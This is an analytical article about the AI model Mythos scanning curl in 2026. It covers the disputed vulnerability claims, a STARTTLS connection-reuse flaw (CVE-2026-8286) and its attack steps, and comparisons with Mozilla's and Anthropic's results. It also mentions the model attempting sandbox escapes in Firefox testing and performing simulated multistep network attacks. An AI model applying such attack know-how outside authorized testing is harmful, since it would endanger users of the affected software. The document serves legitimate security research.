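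Checked format strings guard against mistakes in the templates that C programs use to print messages. These templates contain placeholders, such as `%s` for a piece of text. If a program used text from a server as the template, an attacker could insert placeholders that make the program read or even write memory it shouldn't. curl marks its printing functions so that the compiler compares each template with the values supplied for it, and the project treats every compiler warning as an error. Mythos found that all the templates it checked were fixed text in the source code.

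Finally, curl limits how much it will accept from a server. Each line of a reply from an FTP or mail server can be at most 64 kilobytes long, and each HTTP header line at most 100 kilobytes. These limits stop a hostile server from filling a device's memory with an endless reply. They also keep lengths small enough that later calculations with them can't overflow. For the same reason, libcurl rejects any text setting longer than eight megabytes from an application.

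All five defences deal with the size or form of data, so none of them reliably prevents a use-after-free, which is a mistake of timing. A dynbuf can even cause one, because its contents may move in memory when it grows, and the documentation warns programmers not to keep using the old address. The defences also don't prevent logic errors, such as sending a password over a connection that belongs to someone else. All five supposed vulnerabilities that Mythos reported involved mistakes of timing or logic.

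## How five claimed vulnerabilities became one

Mythos listed its five claims under the heading "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg found the word "confirmed" a little amusing, because only the model had confirmed them. He and his colleagues on the security team spent several hours reviewing the claims and accepted one as a vulnerability. They judged three to be false positives, because curl's documentation already described the shortcomings, and called the other "just a bug".

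The table gives the severity Mythos proposed for each claim, taken from the full log on bagder's GitHub page, and any matching change in curl's May draft of the 8.21.0 release notes.

| What Mythos claimed | Proposed severity | Change in the draft notes |
|---|---|---|
| curl reuses mail, FTP and LDAP connections although the TLS settings differ | Low/medium | Reuse fixed |
| curl reuses one user's SSH connection for another user | Medium | Faulty check removed |
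| curl reuses SSH connections although the rules for trusting the server differ | None of its own | Same check removed |
| curl accepts some certificate options for proxies and then ignores them | Low | curl now checks for support |
| Two threads can change curl's list of HTTPS-only sites at the same time | Medium | None |

### The confirmed vulnerability, CVE-2026-8286

Stenberg withheld the details until curl 8.21.0 came out on 24 June with fixes for 18 vulnerabilities. The one from the scan can be identified by its credit. curl's *CVE-2026-8286* (2026), an advisory headed "wrong STARTTLS connection reuse", names the reporter as "Andrew Nesbitt (powered by Mythos)" and dates the report to 6 May, the day of the scan. It describes the first flaw in the table and lists the same five protocols as the log. The fix changed three functions, according to OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8286* (2026), an entry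 in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, and Mythos had identified two of them as faulty.

STARTTLS is the command that switches an unencrypted connection to TLS. An address beginning with `imaps://` tells curl to encrypt from the start. With `imap://` the connection starts unencrypted, and the program can tell curl to insist on STARTTLS. Either way, before reusing the connection, curl should compare the TLS settings of the two transfers, including whether they require it to check the server's certificate. In simplified form, curl's rule was:

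```
if this type of address is always encrypted
   and the TLS settings differ:
       do not reuse the connection
```

An `imap://` address is not always encrypted, so curl never got as far as comparing the settings, even when both transfers used TLS. An attack would go like this:

1. A program collects mail over `imap://` with STARTTLS, but with certificate checks turned off.
2. An attacker on the network poses as the mail server, and curl doesn't notice.
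3. The program starts a second transfer to the same server, this time with certificate checks turned on.
4. curl reuses the open connection, so the second transfer also goes to the attacker and the check never happens.

Few programs are likely to meet these conditions. The program has to mix checked and unchecked transfers to the same server under the same login, and the attacker has to be able to intercept an unchecked one. Such an attacker can already read that first transfer, so the flaw adds access only to the later ones, which the programmer meant to protect. The curl team rated the flaw as low severity.

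The flaw affects every version from 7.30.0, released in April 2013, to 8.20.0, although curl gained STARTTLS support for the various protocols at different times. It was 13 years old, older than most of curl's vulnerabilities, whose average age is about eight. The curl team does not count it as a C mistake.

The flaw Mythos found resembled earlier ones. In CVE-2022-27782, curl left several TLS and SSH settings out of its checks before reusing a connection. The 2022 fix added them, but curl still compared TLS settings only for addresses that are always encrypted. A more similar flaw became public on 29 April, a week before the scan. bonaire (2026), in *CVE-2026-4873*, showed that a mail transfer that required STARTTLS could reuse an unencrypted connection. By 6 May curl no longer allowed this, but Mythos found that it could still reuse an encrypted connection without checking whether the certificate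 had been verified.

Stefan Eissing, a curl developer, wrote the patch. It went straight into the public code, as is usual for a low-severity flaw, and the draft notes list it among the ordinary bug fixes without indicating that it concerned security. The advisory's only suggestion for users who could neither upgrade nor apply the patch was to avoid the affected types of address.

### The two SSH claims

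Mythos recommended reporting the SSH claims first and the flaw that became CVE-2026-8286 last of the five.

curl can transfer files over SSH, where users often log in with a key file instead of a password. Suppose one program makes transfers for both Alice and Bob. If Alice's connection is still open, curl must not use it for Bob. The username often tells them apart, but code-hosting services commonly have everyone log in as `git`, so that only the key identifies the user.

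The function `ssh_config_matches` was supposed to compare the keys, but Mythos found that both key entries were always empty when it ran. curl records the new transfer's key files only while connecting, which happens after the comparison, and it erases the old connection's key files once login succeeds. The function treats two empty entries as a match. In the test with an SSH server that accepted only Alice's key, Bob's transfer succeeded over Alice's connection.

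According to the log, this is a failure of the fix for CVE-2023-27538, which added the function. That history is wrong, because the 2023 fix, Stenberg's patch *url: fix the SSH connection reuse check*, changed one line in code that already called the function. The check seems to date from Stenberg's May 2022 patch for CVE-2022-27782. The mistake doesn't affect the finding.

The other SSH claim concerns the server's identity. An SSH server proves its identity with its own key, and a program can tell curl which server keys to accept. curl did not compare these settings before reusing a connection, so a transfer that accepted any server key could open a connection to an attacker, and a stricter transfer could then reuse that connection.

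The curl team had already rejected this claim twice. In *Missing server identity policy enforcement in SSH connection reuse*, intrax71 (2026) had described the same gap in the same function, with a test program and a CVSS score of 7.5 (high). spiderchan26 (2026) made the second report in *CURLOPT_SSH_KNOWNHOSTS and host fingerprint pins are silently bypassed*. The team closed both as "not applicable", and they became public in the first week of April. spiderchan26 had also noticed that the function often compared two empty entries, but attributed this to programs that set no key files. Mythos showed that it happened even when Alice and Bob had set different key files.

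Mythos labeled the claim about server keys an addendum to the claim about Alice and Bob, "to avoid count inflation", and gave it no severity rating. It still counted the addendum as one of its five confirmed findings.

The curl team deleted `ssh_config_matches`, a check that always passed. Deleting it does not by itself change which connections curl reuses, so the deletion is not evidence that the team accepted either claim as a vulnerability.

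### Ignored proxy options and the list of HTTPS-only sites

Some programs reach the internet through a proxy, an intermediate server that can have its own certificate. One libcurl option takes a list of revoked certificates to refuse from a proxy, and others restrict who may have issued the proxy's certificate. Not every TLS library supports these options. When a program set one that its TLS library couldn't apply, libcurl reported success and ignored the setting, although it returned an error for the equivalent options for an ordinary server.

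Mythos tested this with wolfSSL. The three options for ordinary servers returned an error, but the three for proxies returned "No error". A programmer could therefore believe that curl was rejecting revoked proxy certificates when it was not. The usual certificate checks still ran, so Mythos proposed a severity of low.

curl's manual does say which TLS libraries support the options, and the project also publishes an overview, curl's *TLS related options and the backends they work with*. Mythos knew about the manual. When it compared the documentation with the code, it came across the same problem again and noted that the manual pages limit these options to OpenSSL and GnuTLS. It kept the claim because it thought that libcurl should return an error instead of quietly dropping a security setting. The curl team changed the code to check for support.

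The last claim involves HSTS, which lets a website tell clients to contact it only over HTTPS. curl keeps a list of such sites, and a program can share one list between several transfers. Looking up a site also deletes expired entries. If two threads look up the same expired entry at once, both may release its memory, which can crash the program or corrupt its data. A lock would make one thread wait for the other. Mythos found that curl used a lock when loading the list from a file but not in four other places, and concluded that the fix for CVE-2023-27537 was incomplete.

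According to curl's manual page on sharing data, however, curl does not support sharing the HSTS list "between multiple concurrent threads". Curl's page on threads repeats the warning. The first warning was part of the 2023 fix, as Fedora's copy of the patch shows. The developers had added one lock and declared the rest unsupported. Mythos missed this. It had compared many security options for TLS, SSH and a few other features with their documentation, but apparently had not checked the page on sharing.

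Stenberg did not say in his May post which claim got which verdict. The HSTS claim is almost certainly one of the three documented shortcomings. The claim judged "just a bug" could be the ignored proxy options or the empty SSH comparison, since the team changed the code in both cases.

Mythos's mistakes were about what counts as a vulnerability in curl, and none of these verdicts means that it misread the code. Running the code did not help it avoid those mistakes. Neither of the two claims it had confirmed by experiment, about Alice's connection and the proxy options, became a CVE, and the claim that did was based only on reading the code.

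### Twenty bugs or 35 findings

Stenberg was much happier with the rest of the report. In May he said it described and explained "about twenty" bugs very nicely, with "barely any false positives". Most had little to do with security, and Mythos had not presented them as vulnerabilities.

One was in a feature that lets users fetch numbered pages by writing a range such as `[1-100]` in an address. If the range ended at 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest number that fits in the variable, curl still added one to it. The result could wrap round, making curl request pages with negative numbers. Only the person typing the command can cause this, so an attacker gains nothing from it.

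The crash on a 150,000-line configuration file had a similar status. The file described a web form with that many fields, and curl's function for handling them called itself once per field until it ran out of stack memory. Under curl's policy, anyone who runs a configuration file written by an attacker is considered already compromised.

Among the ordinary bugs, Mythos prioritized one in Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), an experimental feature that hides from the network which website a user is visiting. If a programmer misspelled the setting, or wrote "Hard" with a capital letter, curl reported success but left the feature off. This bug is much like the claimed vulnerability involving proxy options, but Mythos listed it as an ordinary bug because curl's policy doesn't count flaws in experimental features as vulnerabilities.

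The tests with odd certificates had produced two more findings. With the TLS library mbedTLS, curl accepted a certificate that listed the IP address 127.0.0.1 as a hostname. With wolfSSL, it accepted one issued for `*`, which matches any host. Mythos rated both as probably low-severity but left open whether the problems belonged to curl or to the libraries. Public certificate authorities do not issue such certificates, so the risk is limited to organisations that issue their own.

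In July Stenberg counted 35 findings in the same report. Mythos's own totals come to about 33:

- 5 claimed vulnerabilities
- 2 differences between TLS libraries
- 4 bugs that curl's policy does not treat as vulnerabilities
- 2 open questions for the maintainers
- 3 problems with ECH
- 1 suggested note for the documentation
- about 13 remarks on code quality
- 3 suggestions for making the code more robust

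In May, Stenberg mentioned five claimed vulnerabilities and about 20 bugs, for a total of about 25 findings. The other ten or so in his July count are probably remarks and suggestions that he had not considered bugs.

Stenberg wrote in May that the team was investigating every bug in the report and fixing those it agreed with. The draft notes list 29 bug fixes, eleven of which appear to match something in the log. Three of those concern the claimed vulnerabilities. The other eight include the number range, the web form, a small memory leak in the LDAP code and some tidying of ECH. The team even fixed FTP code that read one byte past the end of a server's reply, which Mythos had mentioned only to explain why it was harmless. The draft has no entry for the two odd certificates.

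### Why the line is a judgement

The accepted flaw and the rejected claim about SSH server keys are nearly the same. In both, a transfer with lax security checks opens a connection to an attacker, and a transfer to the same server that should have stricter checks reuses that connection without making them. One difference is that curl already compared TLS settings for most kinds of connection, so a programmer had reason to expect the same for STARTTLS, but it had never compared the settings for SSH server keys. That is a reasonable basis for accepting one claim and rejecting the other, but it doesn't make a programmer who had specified a server key any safer.

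The appeal to MITRE over names with a leading dot, which curl won in June, raised a similar question. A certificate can cover many websites with a wildcard, so that `*.example.com` is valid for `www.example.com`, and curl checked names against wildcards incorrectly when a name began with a dot. Nobody disputed the bug, but no valid internet name begins with a dot, and the team, as bagder wrote on social media, "didn't consider the flaw CVE material because of the circumstances".

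A dot at the end of a name is different, because `example.com.` is a valid way to write `example.com`. Release 8.21.0 fixed three problems with trailing dots. curl's *CVE-2026-8924* (2026) covers one, which let a website set a "super cookie" that curl also sends to unrelated sites under the same ending, such as `.co.uk`. The curl team rated its severity low. Whether a mishandled dot was a vulnerability or just a bug depended on whether a real website could have such a name.

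MITRE, an outside body, accepted curl's reasoning in the leading-dot case, but that doesn't show that the curl team was right about the four Mythos claims it rejected. Nobody had taken those claims to MITRE by 26 June, when Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026* that the leading-dot case was still curl's only CVE dispute.

The flaw's severity is also open to argument. The Linux distributor Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-8286* (2026) shows a CVSS score of 8.1, or high, for the STARTTLS flaw, but gives it low priority because curl defined it as low. Red Hat, another distributor, rates the flaw "Important" in its own *CVE-2026-8286*, the second-highest of its four grades, because it could expose sensitive data where people rely on STARTTLS. So the "one minor vulnerability" in accounts of the scan is minor by curl's grading. That grading seems more sensible than the 8.1, because many things have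 to coincide in an attack.

### What one in five can tell

One of the five claims was a confirmed vulnerability, a rate of 20%. Stenberg had reported a rate of 15–16% in April for all incoming security reports, but five cases are far too few for a comparison.

Suppose that each claim by Mythos has the same unknown chance *p* of being a real vulnerability. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which one or more successes in five would happen only 2.5% of the time:

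1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.5%

The upper end is the value at which one success or none would be equally rare:

(1 − *p*)⁵ + 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 72%

The result is therefore compatible with a tool whose vulnerability claims are nearly always wrong and with one whose claims are usually right. This range assumes that the five claims are independent, but they are not, because two concern the same SSH function. If those two count as one claim, the rate rises to 25% and the interval runs from about 0.6% to 81%.

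The rate also depends on what counts as a success. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reported that 41 of 45 findings from a later Anthropic scan identified real problems, but that figure includes ordinary bugs. By a similarly generous standard, the May scan's rate was well above one in five, because the curl team changed the code behind four of the five claims.

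## Stenberg's verdict of 11 May and the arguments over it

Stenberg based his verdict more on the length of the list than on the four rejected claims. The list had about 25 entries, and he had expected many more. His conclusion, under the heading "Not particularly 'dangerous'", has two parts, one about publicity and one about the model.

Stenberg had called the alarm in April a successful "marketing stunt", and he now concluded that the hype so far had been "primarily marketing". He saw "no evidence" that "this setup" found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools. He allowed that Mythos might be a little better, but not by enough to make "a significant dent in code analyzing".

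### The qualifications in the same post

Stenberg immediately limited his verdict to what Mythos had found in curl, and said it might be much better on other code bases. He explained the short list by saying that the first AI tools had had many more bugs to find, and easier ones. He also doubted that counting bugs was always a fair way to compare tools, since some bugs matter far more than others.

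Under his next heading, "Still very good", he wrote that all modern AI models were now good at finding security flaws, and that anyone with time and a willingness to experiment could use them to do so. He said a project that had never scanned its code with AI would probably find a huge number of flaws, whether it used Mythos or one of many rivals, and that a project that declined to do so was giving attackers time to find them first. He added that no AI had yet reported a new kind of vulnerability to curl, only new examples of familiar kinds, though more of them than any older tool had found.

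Stenberg didn't think curl was now free of flaws. More reports arrived while he was drafting the post, and he hoped Mythos and other models would scan curl repeatedly until they stopped finding anything. He told the Swedish trade publication etn.se, for its report *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, that he expected people would now want to prove him wrong by running even more AI on curl. The reporter described his outspokenness as partly a strategy to get more bug reports.

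### What the headlines kept

Press coverage spread Stenberg's verdict more widely than its qualifications. The Russian headline in Хакер, *Создатель Curl называет ИИ-модель Mythos маркетинговым трюком* (2026), means "Curl's creator calls the AI model Mythos a marketing stunt". Stenberg had applied "stunt" to the April announcement and the reaction to it, not to the model itself. Root.cz's Czech headline, *Mythos našel v nástrojích Curl jen jedinou málo závažnou bezpečnostní chybu*, gives only the result, a single minor flaw. The headline of heise's German report, *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, also gives only the result. The report's text omits the charge of marketing and describes Stenberg as conciliatory in the end.

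The full articles reported Stenberg's praise for AI analysers more often than his main caveat, that curl was just one code base and Mythos might do much better elsewhere. heise, the Dutch site Security.NL and SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* all reported the praise but left out the caveat, so their readers could not tell that he had declined to judge Mythos on anything but curl. The Japanese trade site @IT (2026) included the caveat, along with nearly everything else in the post.

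Some accounts also wrongly said that Stenberg tested Mythos himself. Хакер says so in its first sentence and mentions only further down that someone else ran the scan and sent him the report.

### An overrated model or an unusually hard target

SecurityWeek reported that security professionals drew opposite conclusions from the result. Some argued that people had audited and tested curl so heavily, including with AI tools, that major flaws were unlikely to remain. They thought the short list showed curl's quality, not a weakness in Mythos. Others agreed with Stenberg and thought that a model as good as Anthropic claimed should have found more.

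The most interesting support for the second group came from Erik Cabetas of the firm Include Security, who said he had spoken to several organisations with access to Mythos and that their results were similar to curl's. If so, curl was no exception. But his account is second-hand, doesn't name the organisations, and conflicts with Anthropic's statement later in May that most of its partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws. Both can be true if Cabetas happened to speak to the less successful partners.

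Davi Ottenheimer, a security researcher and a critic of Anthropic since April, went further in *cURL Toe to Toe With Mythos*, on his blog flyingpenguin. He wrote that he could use free and commodity tools to show heads of security that privileged access to Mythos gained them nothing. He read Stenberg's list of earlier AI tools as an admission of the same thing. It wasn't quite that, because AISLE, ZeroPath and Codex Security found more bugs than Mythos in code that still had more bugs in it, as Stenberg himself had pointed out.

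The argument that curl was a hard target had fewer named supporters. Zaruko's *Mythos* (2026), a blog post from the day of the verdict, called the scan one data point. Stenberg also partly agreed with this side. Two weeks later, in *The pressure*, he noted that "countless people" were now calling curl one of the most scrutinised code bases. He wrote that this might be true, but that it was the result of decades of work, not luck, and did not mean that curl had no security problems left. At that point, the team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release.

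On the programmers' forum Hacker News, the user thombles argued that either Mythos was nothing special, or it was much more powerful and curl had nothing left for it to find. Thombles said that if researchers and new tools found many more vulnerabilities in curl over the next six to twelve months, that would prove Mythos to be hype.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied to Stenberg in public. Its progress report on Project Glasswing, published on 22 May, doesn't mention curl. In that report, Anthropic agreed with him that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but maintained that these models could not find the most sophisticated flaws, or exploit them as effectively as Mythos. The two sides therefore largely agree that AI can find security flaws, but disagree about how far ahead Mythos is.

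### Firefox's 271 vulnerabilities

The strongest evidence against Stenberg's verdict came from Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser. In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified with an early version of Mythos. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla considered Mythos "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. Schneier (2026) called the number of vulnerabilities extraordinary in a blog post, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*.

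When etn.se asked Stenberg why Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and one in curl, he replied that he didn't know enough to explain it. Mozilla's technical account, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, provides much of the information needed to explain the difference. The table also includes Anthropic's scan of open-source projects.

| | curl | Firefox 150 | Anthropic's open-source scan |
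|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 178,000 lines | Roughly 14 million lines of C, C++ and Rust | More than 1,000 projects |
| Earlier AI searches | Three tools over 8–10 months, and many outside reporters | Mainly Opus 4.6, from February 2026 | Varied by project |
| Effort | One recorded session | Many parallel jobs, each on one target file | A few months |
| Testing of findings | Two of five claims tested by experiment | The model builds a test case for each bug | Reviewers reproduce each finding they assess |
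| Who judged | curl's security team | Firefox's own engineers | Mostly six outside security firms |
| Result | 1 of 5 claims accepted | 271 bugs fixed | 1,587 of 1,752 assessed findings valid |

Size accounts for most of the gap. A reader under Stenberg's Mastodon post made a rough count of nine million lines of C and C++ in Firefox 150, plus five million of Rust, a language that prevents most memory-safety flaws. That makes Firefox about 50 times as large as curl without the Rust, and about 80 times with it. If Mythos had found vulnerabilities in curl at the same rate per line, the expected number would have been

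271 × 0.178 / 14 ≈ 3.4 with the Rust code, or

271 × 0.178 / 9 ≈ 5.4 without it.

One is fewer than either figure. If flaws turn up independently of each other, a search that finds 3.4 on average will find one or none about 14% of the time, and a search that finds 5.4 on average will do so 3% of the time. Line for line, curl still did better than Firefox, but the gap is roughly 3 or 5 to 1 rather than 271 to 1.

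The two projects also grade and count bugs differently. Mozilla graded 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low, while curl's single finding was low. But Mozilla grades a bug high based on symptoms, such as a use-after-free that a standard tool detects when the test case runs. It generally doesn't build an exploit to see whether an attacker could use the bug, and assumes that someone could with enough effort. The curl team grades bugs by how likely an attack is. The CVE counts aren't comparable either, because Mozilla bundled its internal findings for Firefox 150 into three CVEs covering 316 bugs in total, including some found by other methods, whereas curl issues one CVE per vulnerability.

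Mozilla's search had a better harness, the software around the model that gives it files and instructions and checks its output. The team built it on Firefox's existing fuzzing system and refined it with Opus 4.6 before Mythos arrived. Each job focused on one file and ran on its own temporary virtual machine. Mozilla paraphrased the core instruction as saying that there was a bug in this part of the code and that the model should find it and build a test case. Other parts of the system removed duplicates and passed the results to the engineers, more than 100 of whom contributed code to the effort. There is no published evidence that the curl scan involved work on that scale.

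A test case is particularly useful for memory errors, because the program visibly fails. Firefox has many places where such errors can occur, since a web page can run the attacker's code, which can arrange events in whatever order is needed. One of the published bugs, a use-after-free, requires a page to trigger nested events and memory clean-up at the right moments. A server that replies to curl has far less control over what curl does next.

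Firefox was no soft target, however. Mozilla has fuzzed it for years, pays outsiders for reports, and employs its own people to attack it. In 2025 it typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month, and in April 2026 it fixed 423. The browser differed from curl mainly in how recently large-scale AI searching had begun. It had got under way in February, so in April Firefox was about where curl had been in the autumn of 2025, when ZeroPath's first lists led to nearly 170 fixes in little more than a month. (Those were mostly ordinary bugs, which makes Mozilla's result the more impressive of the two.)

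Some of the objections to Mozilla's count don't hold up. Firefox shows web pages in a sandbox, a walled-off process. Mozilla says that when the model looked for ways out of the sandbox, it could alter the code inside, on the assumption that an attacker had already taken over that part. Mozilla applies similar rules to human bug hunters. This is more limited than switching off Firefox's protections to inflate the count, which a reader on Mastodon had the impression Mozilla had done. The model also tried many times to escape by a route that Mozilla had closed with an earlier design change, but those attempts failed. curl's defences against memory errors may have had a similar effect.

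A better objection concerns the comparison between 22 and 271. On the Linux news site LWN, one reader complained that a proper experiment would run both models on the same code under the same conditions and test whether the difference was statistically significant. malmedal (2026), in *another positive from the blog*, replied that Mozilla's developers were trying to improve their software, not to write an academic paper, and that their result was still useful to anyone evaluating Mythos. Both are right. Mozilla credits the sudden improvement to more capable models and much better techniques for using them, but its figures don't show how much each contributed. Opus 4.6 also found an "impressive" number of flaws with the new harness.

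Of the 423 bugs fixed in April, Mozilla attributes 271 plus roughly 37 more to Mythos, and roughly 37 to the same system running other models. This is closer to a like-for-like comparison, but Mozilla does not say how much computing each model got, and Mythos presumably got the most once it became available.

### Anthropic's Glasswing figures

Anthropic's May report covers two separate searches. In the first, about 50 partners examined their own software and found more than 10,000 serious flaws in total. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and judged the false positive rate to be better than that of human testers. Anthropic relayed these numbers from its partners, and in most cases nobody else can check them.

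In the second search, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The average was at most 23 per project, about six of them high or critical. In curl, Mythos reported five, none rated above medium. Curl was therefore below average, but the comparison is of limited use without the sizes of the projects, and a few projects with very many reported vulnerabilities could account for much of the average.

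Reviewers had carefully assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 serious findings by 22 May. Most of the reviewers worked for six independent security firms, and Anthropic handled a small number of cases itself. They found that

- 1,094 (62%) were real and deserved a high or critical rating,
- 493 (28%) were real but less severe than Mythos had estimated, and
- 165 (9%) were not real.

The 91% rate of real findings is far higher than curl's one in five, but the two rates measure different things. The reviewers reproduced each problem and reassessed its severity. The SSH and proxy claims that Mythos had demonstrated on curl would probably have passed the first step, but the curl team rejected them. The maintainers of the other projects might also reject some of the 1,587.

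On 23 May, Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, posted the totals from Anthropic's public dashboard to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. According to the dashboard, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them. Only 88 had a CVE or a similar public advisory. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic withholding details while asking for trust.

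Anthropic explained that most of the projects were still within the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw, that some fix flaws without announcing it, and that several overworked maintainers had asked it to slow down. These explanations are plausible, and curl itself was struggling with the number of reports. But five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, and it counted 202 as fixed. The low number of patches doesn't show that the findings are wrong, but it does mean that the evidence for the Glasswing totals came mainly from Anthropic, its partners and the firms that worked with it, whereas anybody can read the curl report and argue with each verdict.

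One finding from the open-source scan is relevant to the idea that well-tested code leaves nothing for Mythos to find. Mythos found a flaw, CVE-2026-5194, in wolfSSL, a TLS library that has a reputation for security and runs on billions of devices. It then built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and so impersonate a bank's website.

### What one short list can show

One weakness of Stenberg's comparison with earlier tools is that each tool leaves fewer bugs for the next to find. Suppose that curl once had 300 bugs that AI analysers could find, and that each analyser finds 60% of those left when its turn comes. The first finds 180, the second 72, the third 29 and the fourth 12. If the fourth were a much better tool that found 90%, it would still find only 17. In both cases the fourth tool finds far fewer bugs than the first, and a reader could hardly tell from the counts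 whether it was an average tool or the best of the four.

The numbers are invented, and real tools overlap less neatly. Still, Mythos was at least the fourth AI analyser used on curl, and it found about 20 bugs after the earlier ones had led to 200 to 300 fixes. That result is consistent with Mythos being no better than the others or much better.

The single minor finding is harder to reconcile with a model that can find large numbers of flaws beyond the reach of other tools. Earlier tools would have left those flaws in curl, so Mythos should have found many. The next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four medium and 14 low, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. In November, Anthropic's own scanner flagged another 45 suspected vulnerabilities, as Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. These later reports made it difficult to defend Mythos by saying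 simply that curl had no such flaws.

By the test that thombles proposed, then, Mythos was hype. But the test leaves out a third possibility, that curl had plenty of flaws and Mythos could have found many more of them with better instructions or more attempts. Take a flaw that a session has a 1% chance of noticing. A single session will almost certainly miss it, while 300 sessions will find it with a probability of

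1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The curl scan was a single session with unknown prompts and budget, whereas Anthropic used about a thousand runs to find its OpenBSD flaw. Dozens of outsiders were also searching curl with their own tools and instructions. It is not surprising that together they found more than a single person did in a day, and the difference is little evidence about any single model.

A more skilled operator might have got more out of Mythos, but the unknown operator may also have contributed a lot, for instance by suggesting the search for variants of old flaws, which produced three of the five claims. The same doubt applies to the earlier tools. Rogers and the curl maintainers spent many hours sorting ZeroPath's raw output, so the tool alone did not produce its 170 fixes.

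Nobody is known to have run another model on the same commit with the same instructions. Stenberg's statement that he saw "no evidence" of a large advantage is accurate, but without such a comparison, the scan would have been unlikely to reveal one even if it existed. His further conclusion of "primarily marketing" depends on his view of the publicity, since a scan of curl can't show why Anthropic announced the model as it did.

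The claim "not particularly dangerous" goes furthest beyond the evidence. Anthropic's main worry was exploitation, which the curl scan didn't test. The UK government's AI Security Institute did test it, and Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, as Anthropic's May report notes. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* also cites the institute's finding that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on networks by itself.

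Exploiting flaws and finding them may be linked. In the Mastodon discussion, the computer scientist David Chisnall argued that Mythos differs from other analysers because it tries to build a working demonstration of each flaw. This reduces false positives but misses real flaws that it fails to demonstrate. If Chisnall is right, the curl scan made little use of the model's main strength, since it included demonstrations for only two of its five claims.

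### What a fair comparison would need

Readers of Stenberg's Mastodon post suggested two better experiments. One was to give Mythos a version of curl from before fuzzing and similar tools, and count how many of its now-known flaws the model could find. The other was to put back all the flaws that AI tools had found in curl and see which models, and how cheap a model, could find half, three quarters, or all of them.

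Both would solve the problem of leftovers, because every tool would start from the same code. But a model may have learned about curl's published vulnerabilities in training, and could then recognise a flaw without having to find it.

The commit that Mythos scanned on 6 May offers a way round this. Researchers have since found many vulnerabilities that were already in it, and nobody had published them when the models of that spring were trained. A fair test could go like this:

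1. Give each model the code as it stood on 6 May, without internet access or any later information about curl.
2. Use the same harness and prompts for all of them, and allow each the same amount of money.
3. Repeat every search several times.
4. Have the curl team judge the findings without knowing which model produced them.
5. Count the confirmed vulnerabilities by severity, including any that were still unknown, together with the false positives and the hours spent on triage.

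Chisnall suggested a baseline in which a conventional analyser picks out suspicious places in the code and a fuzzer then tries to reach them, with as much computing power as the language models use. This would show how much of the AI tools' success comes from the models and how much from searching with more computing power.

Even this test might not separate two models clearly. If one found 12 of 20 known flaws and the other found six, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in nine between equally good models. The test would need more flaws, and therefore more projects, preferably including some that AI tools have barely examined. Exploitation would need a separate test, in which each model tries to turn the same confirmed flaws into working attacks.

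## What other searches found in the same code, May to August 2026

Other people soon began finding the flaws that such a test would need. On Thursday 14 May, three days after Stenberg published his verdict, the curl project received 18 security reports within 24 hours. He wrote in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* that two years earlier, the project would have taken two months to receive that many. By the following Monday, the team had assessed most of them and had seven confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release.

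Stenberg's post may have attracted some of these reports. He had told etn.se that he expected people to try to prove him wrong, and AISLE reported a 25-year-old flaw two days after the post. But curl had been getting a report every 20 hours since mid-April, so the post explains the peak better than the general level.

The number of confirmed vulnerabilities reached eleven on 22 May, with half the release cycle still to go. That equalled the record for one release, which dated from the 2016 audit. According to Security.NL, Stenberg called it the most intense period he had known as curl's maintainer. On LinkedIn he explained that AI tools had become very good and people were using them on curl's code. He added that Mythos had found none of the new vulnerabilities, and that focusing on it was a distraction because there were plenty of good models.

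He must have meant the vulnerabilities reported after the scan, since the one from the scan was due to appear in the same release. His statement is hard to check because the curl team knows only what reporters tell it about their tools. Someone with access through Project Glasswing could have used Mythos without mentioning it. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* that basically all the pending reports had involved AI to some extent. He also partly credited the "big Mythos scare" with making many organisations aware of what people can do with AI.

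### The strain on the security team

On 26 May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The reports were also better than ever, but they were no less work, because the team has to grade the severity of each real vulnerability, patch it and write an advisory, whereas it can close a false report once it finds the error.

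Stenberg was spending almost all his time on the security reports. He has worked full-time on curl since 2019, typically 50 hours a week, and was now working more. His wife had said for the first time that she was concerned about his hours, and he thought he might soon have to reduce them. He was also worried about his colleagues. The team could have ignored the reports, he wrote, but it felt responsible for software it had helped put on every device. It also had to keep up with new reports, because a growing list of possible security problems "takes a mental toll".

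Stenberg asked companies that build curl into commercial products to buy support contracts, so that the project could pay more developers. He did not expect much to change, and he admitted he was jealous of some other projects that had got money and staff after a disastrous bug. Meanwhile, other work on curl slowed, and in early June he apologised on the project's mailing list for merging so few of the changes other people had proposed.

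### The 18 vulnerabilities in curl 8.21.0

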